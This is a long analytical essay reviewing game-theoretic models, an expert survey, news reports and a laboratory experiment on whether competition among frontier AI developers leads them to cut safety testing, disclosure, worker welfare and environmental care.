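# Evidence on whether the AI race erodes safety testing, transparency, working conditions and the environment

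## What is said to be given up, and how competition could cause it

An AI race is a competition among companies, or among countries, to build and release more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. The leading competitors are frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train models at or near the highest level of capability. They work under competitive pressure because each expects to lose customers, investment, staff or influence to a rival that moves faster. People usually credit competition with lower prices and better products. Critics of the AI race say it also has drawbacks, and they often cite five.

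- Testing time. Before a release, developers run pre-deployment evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its testers days, sometimes less than a week, where testers of GPT-4 in 2023 had six months, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.
- Evaluation rigour. Testers can have plenty of time and still do shallow work, for want of staff or computing power. The same newspaper story, which relied on eight people familiar with the matter, also described OpenAI's tests as less thorough and short of resources, as *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) relates.
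- Transparency. A developer might release a model and publish its system card, the report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, weeks later or never.
- Worker welfare. A contractor might win business by paying less to data workers, the people who label, write, rate or moderate the material that developers use to train and check models. A developer's own engineers might work through every weekend before a launch.
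- Energy and environmental costs. A company that will not wait for a grid connection might run a data centre on gas turbines, and the people next door breathe the exhaust.

### Two companies and one safeguard

Competition could lead a company that wants to be careful to cut a safeguard. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each have a model nearly ready to sell. Each can test its model fully for six months, or hurry and test for two weeks. The market is worth 10 units of profit. If the companies release together, they earn 5 each; if one releases first, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. Each hurried release also risks an accident, with an expected loss of 2 to the company that hurried and 2 to its rival, since a bad accident frightens customers away from both. Each cell below lists Alder's result first.

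| | Birch tests fully | Birch hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Alder tests fully | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| Alder hurries | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Birch tests fully, Alder makes 5 by testing fully and 6 by hurrying. If Birch hurries, Alder makes 0 by testing fully and 1 by hurrying. Alder therefore hurries whatever it expects Birch to do, and Birch hurries for the same reason. Each makes 1 and gains no market share, when each could have made 5 if both had tested fully.

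The result depends on hurrying gaining a company more market (3 units) than its expected loss (2). Full testing would be the better choice, whatever the other company does, if the advantage of being early shrank so that the early company took 6 and the late one 4. The same would be true if the advantage stayed the same but courts and regulators raised the hurrying company's own expected loss from 2 to 4.

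Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then researchers at OpenAI, discussed two reasons why competition might not erode safety in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They conceded that being early may bring no advantage in AI, because a latecomer can copy the leader's research and learn from the leader's mistakes, and said their paper analyzed the more pessimistic scenarios in which being first is an advantage. They also asked why drug companies, which have much to gain from reaching the market quickly, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer was that law, regulation and customers already penalize drug companies for much of the harm that unsafe products do. They thought these incentives were weaker in AI, where buyers, regulators and sometimes the developers themselves cannot tell how risky a system is.

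Trust can also matter. It doesn't in the table above, because hurrying is the better choice whatever the other company does. But suppose customers punish a company that hurries alone, so that it makes 4 instead of 6. Let *p* be Alder's estimate of the probability that Birch will test fully. Full testing is then worth 5*p* to Alder and hurrying is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), so testing is the better choice only if *p* is above one half. Two companies that would both rather test fully can therefore still both hurry, because each doubts that the other will test.

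Askell and colleagues gave the general condition. A company does better by cooperating, which here means keeping the safeguard, when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*,

where *a* is its payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it alone defects and *d* if both defect. Their five factors that favour cooperation correspond to the five letters: high trust (*p*), shared upside (*a*), low exposure to being the only careful one (*b*), low advantage from cheating (*c*) and a shared downside if everyone cheats (*d*). Transparency therefore has a double role in this subject. It is one of the five things that competition may erode, and it is also how a company shows a rival that its own safeguard is still there.

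A table of this kind simplifies the industry. Companies decide how much to test as well as whether to test, and they may test too little because they misjudge a risk, without intending to cheat anyone. They also compete over many releases, so each can respond to a rival that took shortcuts or held back from them. Askell and colleagues thought that single-round tables make the problem look harder to solve than it is.

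### From fishermen to frontier developers

People made this argument about other kinds of competition before applying it to AI companies. In 2014 the blogger Scott Alexander published "Meditations on Moloch", an essay on how people who each follow their own incentives can produce a result that all of them dislike. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, summarises its fourteen cases, which include fishermen who each skip the filter that would benefit the group, and employers in a highly competitive market who cannot afford to pay a living wage. Alexander argued that where competition is intense enough, participants give up anything they can trade for an advantage. Once everyone has done this, nobody has an advantage, and they have all lost what they gave up.

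Mowshowitz objects that this describes perfect competition, with many sellers, identical products, free entry and fully informed buyers, and that real markets seldom come near it. For example, kingdoms do not reliably expand until they break, and sellers do not keep putting poison in the coffee. The objection has some force for frontier AI, which has a handful of developers and is enormously expensive to enter, so those companies have room to keep a safeguard that puts them at some disadvantage. It is evidence against the idea that competition must strip away every value, but not against the more modest idea that competition weakens some of them. Mowshowitz also does not extend the reassurance to very powerful AI.

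Askell and colleagues wrote only that competitive pressure "could" lead companies to underinvest in safety. They called it an open question whether an AI race would produce a collective action problem, meaning a situation in which everyone would gain if all cooperated but each expects to do better by defecting. They wanted companies to hold to a common minimum standard of safety while competing on everything else. Later writers have put the matter more strongly. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, builds on their paper and on OpenAI's Charter, a public statement of principles in which the company expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Felstead adds a legal obstacle, which is that developers may avoid agreeing on safety measures for fear that antitrust authorities will treat the agreement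 as collusion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025), a proposal for compulsory insurance, states that "competition is driving a race to the bottom" on catastrophic risk. This may be true, but establishing it would take evidence other than a payoff table.

### Costs that fall on other people

So far the accident has hurt only Alder and Birch. Suppose each hurried release also does an expected 3 units of harm to the public. The numbers in the table stay the same, because neither company bears this harm. Harm that falls on people who neither chose the activity nor are compensated for it is called an externality. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen cars recalled for a brake fault that could have injured pedestrians as well as the cars' buyers.

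Externalities matter here because they can produce bad behaviour with no race at all. To see whether competition caused a harm, we can consider the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without competition. Without Birch, Alder gets the whole market of 10 whenever it releases and would only lose 2 by hurrying, so (leaving aside the money from selling sooner) it tests fully. Competition therefore caused the hurried test in this example. Now suppose that dirty power saves Alder 1 unit and does 3 units of harm to its neighbours. Alder uses it whether or not Birch is in the market. A rival may still increase the pollution by making Alder build more, or build before cleaner power is ready, but then the race is to blame only for the extra pollution.

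Pay is more complicated, because companies compete for workers as well as for customers. Competing on price pushes wages down, while competing for the same workers pushes them up. Felstead mentions the ever-growing pay packages that frontier developers use to attract leading researchers. Data workers with few alternative employers face the downward pressure without much of the upward pressure, though a monopolist could be an even worse employer for them.

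Competition can explain only part of a company's secrecy, which places transparency between testing and pollution. Publishing how a model was trained and tested helps rivals, and a company without rivals would not have that reason for secrecy. But publishing also helps regulators, journalists and people considering a lawsuit, and a monopolist would have just as much reason to keep the information from them.

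Even in the testing example, a company without competitors would not necessarily test enough. Askell and colleagues expected a company that was certain to be first to invest in safety only as far as customers, courts and regulators gave it reason to. If the worst accident would cost more than the company could ever pay, the company has reason to discount that risk, whether or not it has competitors. A developer that could also shut out later entrants would feel less pressure from customers.

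### What a panel of experts believes

Many specialists take the argument seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 participants from 37 countries, run in three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Participants considered 24 risks over the next five years. One was "competitive dynamics", defined as developers or states racing to develop and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems".

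The mean severity rating for competitive dynamics was 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), level at the top of the list with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics at 16.6% (95% interval 12.0 to 21.6) if companies and governments carried on as they were. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective countermeasures, the figure fell to 7%, one of the largest drops in the study. The chance of catastrophic environmental harm from AI was still 12% with countermeasures. Each expert had to imagine the countermeasures, and Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk with a high starting figure has further to fall, so the results may not mean that experts think racing is easier to fix than pollution.

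These numbers are the opinions of a fairly small group. Experts rated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise, so 68 rated competitive dynamics and 34 rated environmental harm. People who choose to study a danger may well rate it higher than others would. When the whole panel picked its three greatest concerns, competitive dynamics did not make the top five. Only nine participants reported working at a frontier AI company, where they might have seen a safeguard dropped to meet a deadline. More important, the definition already includes the causal link that is in dispute. The panel judged how bad the effects of racing would be, but it could not measure whether racing causes them.

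### Telling a race from other causes

City AM, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* all relay one Financial Times story from 2025, so they count as one piece of evidence. Even if the story is right and OpenAI's testing did shrink from months to days, something other than a race could have caused it. Better tools might have made testing faster. The company's culture might favour quick releases regardless of competitors, or managers might have been saving money. Weak regulation is another possible cause, since City AM noted that neither Britain nor the United States had binding rules on such testing at the time. But it is hard to treat weak regulation as a rival explanation, because it also allows competitive pressure to affect testing. For electricity and water, the obvious alternative explanation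 is growth in demand, since more people using AI means more data centres even if one company owns them all.

Some signs would suggest that competition is the cause, though none is decisive alone. One is timing, as when a company drops a safeguard just after a rival's launch. But frontier developers release models so often that almost any decision follows somebody's launch by a few weeks, so timing is stronger evidence when the same company responds in the same way repeatedly. Comparing companies is a better test, because if racing is the cause, developers with a rival close behind should cut more than those with a comfortable lead, as Askell and colleagues would predict.

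The Decoder reports that sources attributed OpenAI's haste to a wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. This is stronger evidence than a critic's inference, but the sources may not have made the decision, and it is convenient for a company to believe that its rivals forced it to hurry.

The strongest evidence that competition is the cause would be an effect that disappears when competition eases, for example because a rival drops out or all developers accept the same rule. Such cases are rare in the industry, so researchers have made the comparison in a laboratory experiment and in formal models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, models competing developers and compares them with the same developers under a common rule.

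## Mathematical models of racing developers

What comes out of a formal model depends on what the modeller put in, so the assumptions deserve as much attention as the results.

### Winning by skipping precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team can therefore make up for modest capability by skipping precautions, but this gains little when µ is large, because capability then mostly decides the race.

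A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. A company that cared only about its own profit, and expected to earn nothing for coming second, would have *e* = 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All the teams then face the same decision and choose the same *s*. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/µ. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is *ε* × *se*/µ. The cost comes from the cases in which the team would have won anyway. These have probability 1/*n*, and a disaster is now more likely in them by *ε*, so the cost is *ε*/*n*. The team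 stops cutting when gain and cost are equal, which gives

*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if µ is at least *e* × *n*. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by departing alone.

With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. A team with four rivals will probably not win anyway, so it has less to lose by being careless.

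If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams cut safety more, since they have little chance of winning otherwise. In the two-team example, each team's best choice is a safety level of half its capability. The more capable team wins. Its capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the chance of disaster doubles to 50%.

In the final case, every developer has full information. The leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by some gap Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety lower than the leader's by Δ, so it would get *s* − Δ from winning, where *s* is the leader's safety. It gets *s*(1 − *e*) from losing. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile whenever *s* is above Δ/*e*, and the leader keeps its safety down to Δ/*e* to prevent it. The smaller the gap, the fewer precautions the leader can take without being overtaken, and with a rival just behind it can take almost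 none. Averaged over all possible gaps, the chance of disaster in the example is 52%.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster at µ = 1.5:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

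Less hostility always lowers the risk in this model. Adding teams usually raises it, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Extra teams can then lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat a large field. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 6, for example, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%.

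The modellers were surprised to find that, in their model, ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge. They classed this as an information hazard, a case in which people would be better off not knowing something. In 2013 they thought that real AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, since organisations knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Frontier developers can now try one another's released AI models, which puts them nearer to the last column, at least for those models.

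### Racing and pacing over time

Each of those teams chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to anything it learns afterwards. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can instead change speed at any moment and see each other's changes. Each company's capability rises at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger unless the more capable company's capability is above the threshold. While it is, both companies face a hazard, meaning a chance per year of a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

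A company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Development costs nothing, so if both companies race, each one's profit grows at α − β a year.

In the easiest case to work through, the hazard is a constant, λ, whenever the leader is above the threshold. Both companies start level, exactly on the threshold, and discount future profits at an annual rate *r*.

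If both pace, they move at speed *g*, stay on the threshold and run no risk. Their profits grow at *g*(α − β) a year. For each dollar of initial annual profit, the whole stream is worth

1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow at the full α − β, but they arrive only if there has been no disaster. The hazard works like an addition to the discount rate, so the stream is worth

1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β)).

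Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger. The discount rate cancels, leaving

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the companies give up by pacing. Both are better off pacing if the annual risk from racing is at least that large. Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed (*g* = 0.5) and α − β is 0.10. Racing then gives profit growth of 10% a year and pacing gives 5%, so the companies should pace if the risk is at least 5% a year. At a discount rate of 15%, pacing is worth $10 per dollar of initial profit. Racing is worth $20 with no risk, $10 with a risk of 5% and about $7.70 with a risk of 8%.

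A hazard of 5% a year adds up to a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. Two companies facing a slightly lower hazard would both prefer to race when they compare only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also counted the losses to everyone else.

When the hazard is above this cutoff, joint pacing is an equilibrium, but joint racing may be one too. Two companies that slow down together each lose some of their own growth and gain something from the rival's slower progress, for a net loss of α − β per unit of capability. A company that slows down alone loses the full α, because its rival keeps going. Racing therefore remains the best reply to a racing rival until the hazard reaches (1 − *g*)α. If α is 0.30 and β is 0.20, that second cutoff is 15% a year. Between 5% and 15%, both companies would be better off if they both paced, but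 neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. If the two are level and one slows down, the other takes the lead and the danger stays the same.

A company that is ahead has a little more influence, since it can hold the frontier at the threshold until its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader tries this against a rival that will race whatever happens. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow, only about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing immediately. The slowdown brings a brief period of safety, followed by the same race with no lead. It would have been worthwhile for the leader if the rival had been willing to pace once it caught up.

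Pacing also becomes unattractive if the companies wait too long. During a pause, existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up, and profits stop growing. With a hazard of 8% and the other numbers unchanged, two evenly matched companies do better to pause only if safety will catch up within about 2.3 years. If it will take longer, both prefer to keep racing and accept the risk. Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive because companies give up less growth. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two cutoffs from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%.

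### Hidden capabilities

In the model so far, each company sees exactly how capable the other is, but real developers have unreleased AI models. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag *L* between building a capability and deploying it. A capability earns profits, creates danger and becomes known to the rival only once it is deployed.

Suppose both companies have agreed to pace, and each will race forever if it finds the other cheating. A company that secretly races has a lag *L* before its rival can notice. By then it has built a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which the rival can't close because neither company can go faster than full speed. A longer lag makes cheating more rewarding, and beyond some critical lag pacing stops being an equilibrium, even though both companies would still prefer mutual pacing to a mutual race.

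With the same numbers as before and a hazard of 8%, the critical lag is about 3.1 years. At 6% it falls to one year, because joint pacing is then only slightly better than joint racing and a modest head start can tempt a company to cheat. Below 5%, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing, and at 15% or more, pacing holds however long the lag. The profit rates are invented, so these figures don't indicate how long a real developer could keep a model hidden.

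Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before they deploy it. They suggest embedding an external evaluator, such as METR, to test a developer's models.

This seems to contradict the earlier finding that information increases the danger, but the models differ in what a team can do with the information. In the 2013 model, a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions and no later chance to punish or reward anyone. When companies can respond to each other, knowing that a rival will soon see what they do gives them a reason to keep to the agreement. Frontier developers are closer to this second situation because they release model after model. The 2013 model might describe them better if one final sprint were going to decide the race.

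### How much faster, and why

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate the size of the effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to use for capability research. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Knowledge from safety research builds up each month and makes every later stage less dangerous. A slower company therefore reaches the dangerous stages better prepared, but it also spends longer in each of them.

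The companies hurry for two reasons. The first is a contest for a commercial prize, in which a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. The second is what Gan calls the hazard externality, in which a catastrophe at any company ruins all three, but each company bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds.

Gan measures the two forces by asking how much a month of delay must reduce the hazard before a company will accept it. Let *N* be the number of companies, *r* the monthly discount rate, π the prize's share of everything at stake, and κ the strength of the contest, meaning how much an early arrival improves the odds. The required reduction is

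- *r* under a common rule that sets one research share for everybody, since all the hazard counts and nobody can get ahead;
- *N* × *r* if the companies choose separately but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize;
- *N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π if they race for it.

With *r* at 0.25%, three companies, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, these come to 0.25%, 0.75% and about 8.3%. A racing company therefore requires a month's delay to add 33 times as much safety as the three companies would require if they decided together. The outcomes also differ greatly.

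| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each company counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Separate choices, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the prize for speed closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91% of the gap. If the companies already count all the hazard they add, removing the prize closes only 39% of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders in which these changes can be made, the share is 65%. The prize and the ignored hazard strengthen each other's effect, because a company that ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates is also more willing to take risks for the prize.

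The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose to spend 50% on research. The model itself adds the comparison with the other rows. Even in that comparison, much of the contest's importance follows from the assumed 50%, because discounting and the hazard externality are too weak to make companies race that fast, so the contest has to account for the rest.

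When Gan varied the inputs, the direction of the result mostly held, but its size changed a lot. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule lowers that chance to 3.8%, and the contest explains 44% of the gap on average. If the contest is half as strong, racing takes 29 months and carries a 49% chance of catastrophe. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest makes companies choose the assumed 50%. Gan acknowledges that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%, though those estimates aren't conditional on a takeoff at full speed.

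The model's most important assumption is that waiting improves safety. If safety research produced no useful knowledge over time, a longer takeoff would only add months of exposure, and the model would provide no reason to slow down, either for racing companies or under the common rule. Anyone who doubts that safety research can use the extra time should not be persuaded by the 69-month figure. The common rule is also extreme, since it nearly halts capability research for more than five years. A rule that could delay arrival by at most 12 months would leave the chance of catastrophe at 47%.

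Gan uses the model to predict the effect of the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies voluntarily accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. The accord does not change the value of arriving early, so the predicted race is no slower. If the audits led every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, racing companies would raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. A common rule with the same share of computing power for safety would lower it to 4.1%.

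So the audits could still do a lot of good in this model, and it may exaggerate how much companies would speed up in response. The extra research uses computing power taken from customers, which doesn't hurt companies in the model because their payoffs exclude customer revenue during the takeoff. A real company that had to pay for its chips would find it harder to take computing power from customers. The model also doesn't cover whether the auditors would catch a dangerous system.

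Restraint by one company reduces the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule does. If one of the three companies cuts its research to the common-rule level of 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of the one they would get if all three made the same cut.

### One rival or many

Most of these results compare racing with cooperation, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a merger would want to know whether five competitors are more dangerous than two.

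*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of mental tasks. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of getting there first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom but delays AGI. In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, which raises both the industry's total speed and the risk of doom if AGI arrives.

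They also find a critical market size above which firms expect to lose from the arrival of AGI but race anyway. Below it, they expect to gain. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AGI brings a 30% chance of a disaster costing every firm 20, and otherwise a prize of 30 for the winner. With three equal firms, each expects 7 from the prize and a loss of 6 from the disaster, a net gain of 1. With four, each expects only 5.25 from the prize, a net loss of 0.75 compared with nobody building AGI. But a firm that drops out while the others continue still expects to lose 6, so it stays in. Dziuda likewise explains, in UChicago Harris's (2026) account of the work, that firms suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

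This is one explanation for why company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on building it. They may sincerely want a rule that binds everyone. But a company that hoped regulation would burden its smaller rivals could also behave this way, and we can't tell from the model which motive a particular leader has.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but that the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical size. In a market with few firms, extra resources can improve safety because each firm has more to spend on both safety and speed. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk in some markets and reduce it in others. UChicago Harris also reports that a firm can benefit from credibly committing to a slower, safer approach, because its competitors should then slow down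 too. In Gan's model, companies respond this way to a large cut by one of them, but only partly.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had earlier reached a nearly opposite conclusion about adding competitors. In the model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions improve its chance of winning, but a catastrophe strikes everyone if the least restricted version crosses a danger level that nobody knows in advance. All players end up with the same restrictions, and the player who most wants to win determines how loose they are. Recklessness is greatest with two competitors. A single developer would be more careful, and adding competitors beyond two also reduces recklessness. With many players, a small relaxation is less likely to decide who wins, so it is less worth the risk.

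Under Polborn's equilibrium condition, however, two players are worse than three only if the most eager player's gain from winning is no larger than its loss from a catastrophe. If the gain is larger, a third player makes things worse, and further players then make them better. Polborn also finds that if a small technical advantage is nearly certain to decide the contest, every player drops all restrictions, however small the gain is compared with the loss.

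In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. These figures assume that, for any given research share, adding companies doesn't change the industry's total hazard. If each additional company instead brings its own hazard, companies may race less hard as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

The models disagree largely because they make different assumptions about resources and about the source of the catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues split a fixed pool of resources among more firms, while Gan gives each new firm its own computing power. Polborn makes the danger depend on the least careful firm, while Gan adds up the danger from all of them. Nobody knows which of these assumptions best describe frontier AI. The claim that some competition is more dangerous than none has much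 more support from the models than the claim that every extra competitor adds to the danger.

### What the models take for granted

All five models assume that being safer means being slower or weaker. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from a team's score, Polborn makes restrictions weaken the product, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make firms take safety spending out of the budget for speed. None of the models allows for the possibility that safety work makes an AI system more reliable and so easier to sell, in which case a company might do more of it under competition. The models can show how much competition would reduce safety if this trade-off exists, but they can't be evidence that it does.

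The models also represent testing only loosely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can't cut safety work, because the threshold rises at the same speed whatever they do. Gan fixes safety research at 5% of computing power. In both models, companies advance faster than their safeguards without removing any, which is a different failure from cutting testing time from months to a week.

Three of the models include information, but only as something that affects the race. None of them lets a company choose to publish less because a rival might benefit, so they don't show whether competition reduces disclosure. Gan calculates what would happen if every company immediately published all its capability findings. No company could then get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies publish late and keep much of their research private, and foreign rivals can read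 what they publish.

None of the models includes labour or pollution, and their results would be hard to extend to either. In every model, the catastrophe also hurts the company that causes it, so even a selfish company has some reason for restraint. Low pay and turbine exhaust mostly hurt other people, so the shared fear of catastrophe that can slow the two companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model would not make them raise wages or install filters.

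Finally, the players in these models calculate their best choice perfectly and expect everyone else to do the same. Real people facing similar payoffs may be more trusting or more reckless, so their behavior has to be tested in experiments.

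## Experiments on racing, and competition's effect on testing in other industries

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to take part in a simple race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research, and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others dropped out after taking too long over a step. Each participant played a company competing against someone else's for "technological supremacy".

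In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points at once, whatever the opponent did:

| | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players couldn't plan for the end. When the race ended, the player who had taken more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 points each. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had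 a 30% chance of a setback.

### The predictions that failed

The researchers preregistered two predictions, recording them before collecting data so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. They expected players to choose Safe more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap. They also expected a player's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often the player chose Unsafe.

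Neither prediction held. After the first round, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time under both caps, and their choice of gamble had no detectable connection with how they raced.

The researchers then added the group with the 10% cap, whose members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The gap between this group and the other two was barely statistically significant, and it is hard to interpret because the groups took part at different times and differed in nationality. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The differences between the caps were no longer significant after controlling for nationality and other personal characteristics.

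The cap may have mattered so little because the prize was so large. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always chooses Safe, a player who also always chooses Safe gets 9 points from the rounds and half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize and finishes with 110.4 points if there is no setback. Even under the 90% cap, the chance of a setback is only 10%, so the expected total is about 99. A high cap makes it very risky to choose Unsafe every round, but not to choose it just often enough to win.

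### Reacting to a rival

After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Such exploratory results are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, since anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some that arose by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The main analyses used logistic regression, which estimates how different factors change the odds of a choice. The coefficient for this effect was about 0.6, which multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 and would raise a 50% chance to 65%.

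The preregistered statistical model, which lets each pair have its own general level of risk-taking, gave a coefficient of only 0.28. That narrowly missed significance and would raise the 50% to 57%. Accounting for differences between pairs matters because two players who settle into choosing Unsafe early will keep matching each other's last move, even if neither is still reacting to the other. The true effect could well be smaller than 0.6.

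The evidence about falling behind is weaker and depends on the analysis. In the table below, a negative number means that players chose Unsafe more often when they had a smaller lead or were further behind.

| What the analysis included | Effect of being one step further ahead | Significant at the usual 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Both players' last moves and race position, as separate effects | +0.11 | No |
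| The same, plus the player's first move | +0.07 | No |
| Last moves and race position in combination | −0.24 | No |
| The same, plus the player's first move | −0.30 | Yes (*p* = 0.048) |
| The preregistered model | −0.29 | No (*p* = 0.064) |

The three negative numbers apply only when both players had just chosen Safe. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the coefficients in the one significant analysis add up to about +0.17, so being ahead was associated with more risk-taking. Players who fell behind after a Safe round may have taken more risks to catch up, but the experiment does not show that this is generally true.

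The paper's title therefore overstates its results. The researchers did not randomly assign players to be ahead or behind. Players' positions depended on their own and their opponents' earlier choices, so a cautious player would tend to fall behind and a reckless one to get ahead, and that same caution or recklessness would also affect their next choice.

A bigger problem is that the experiment can't isolate the effect of competition, because every participant had a rival and a prize for beating that rival. Unsafe paid 1.4 points more than Safe in every round, so people might have chosen it often even without a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they held competition constant and changed only the risk. A direct test would randomly assign some participants to make the same choices under the same risk, but with no rival and with pay based on their own progress. If they chose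 Unsafe 30% of the time and the racing participants chose it 56% of the time, competition would account for the difference of 26 percentage points.

The setback also differs from an AI accident in that it hurt only the player who caused it and could only happen to a winner. A player who was far behind so had little to lose by choosing Unsafe, whereas a real company can cause an expensive accident while in second place.

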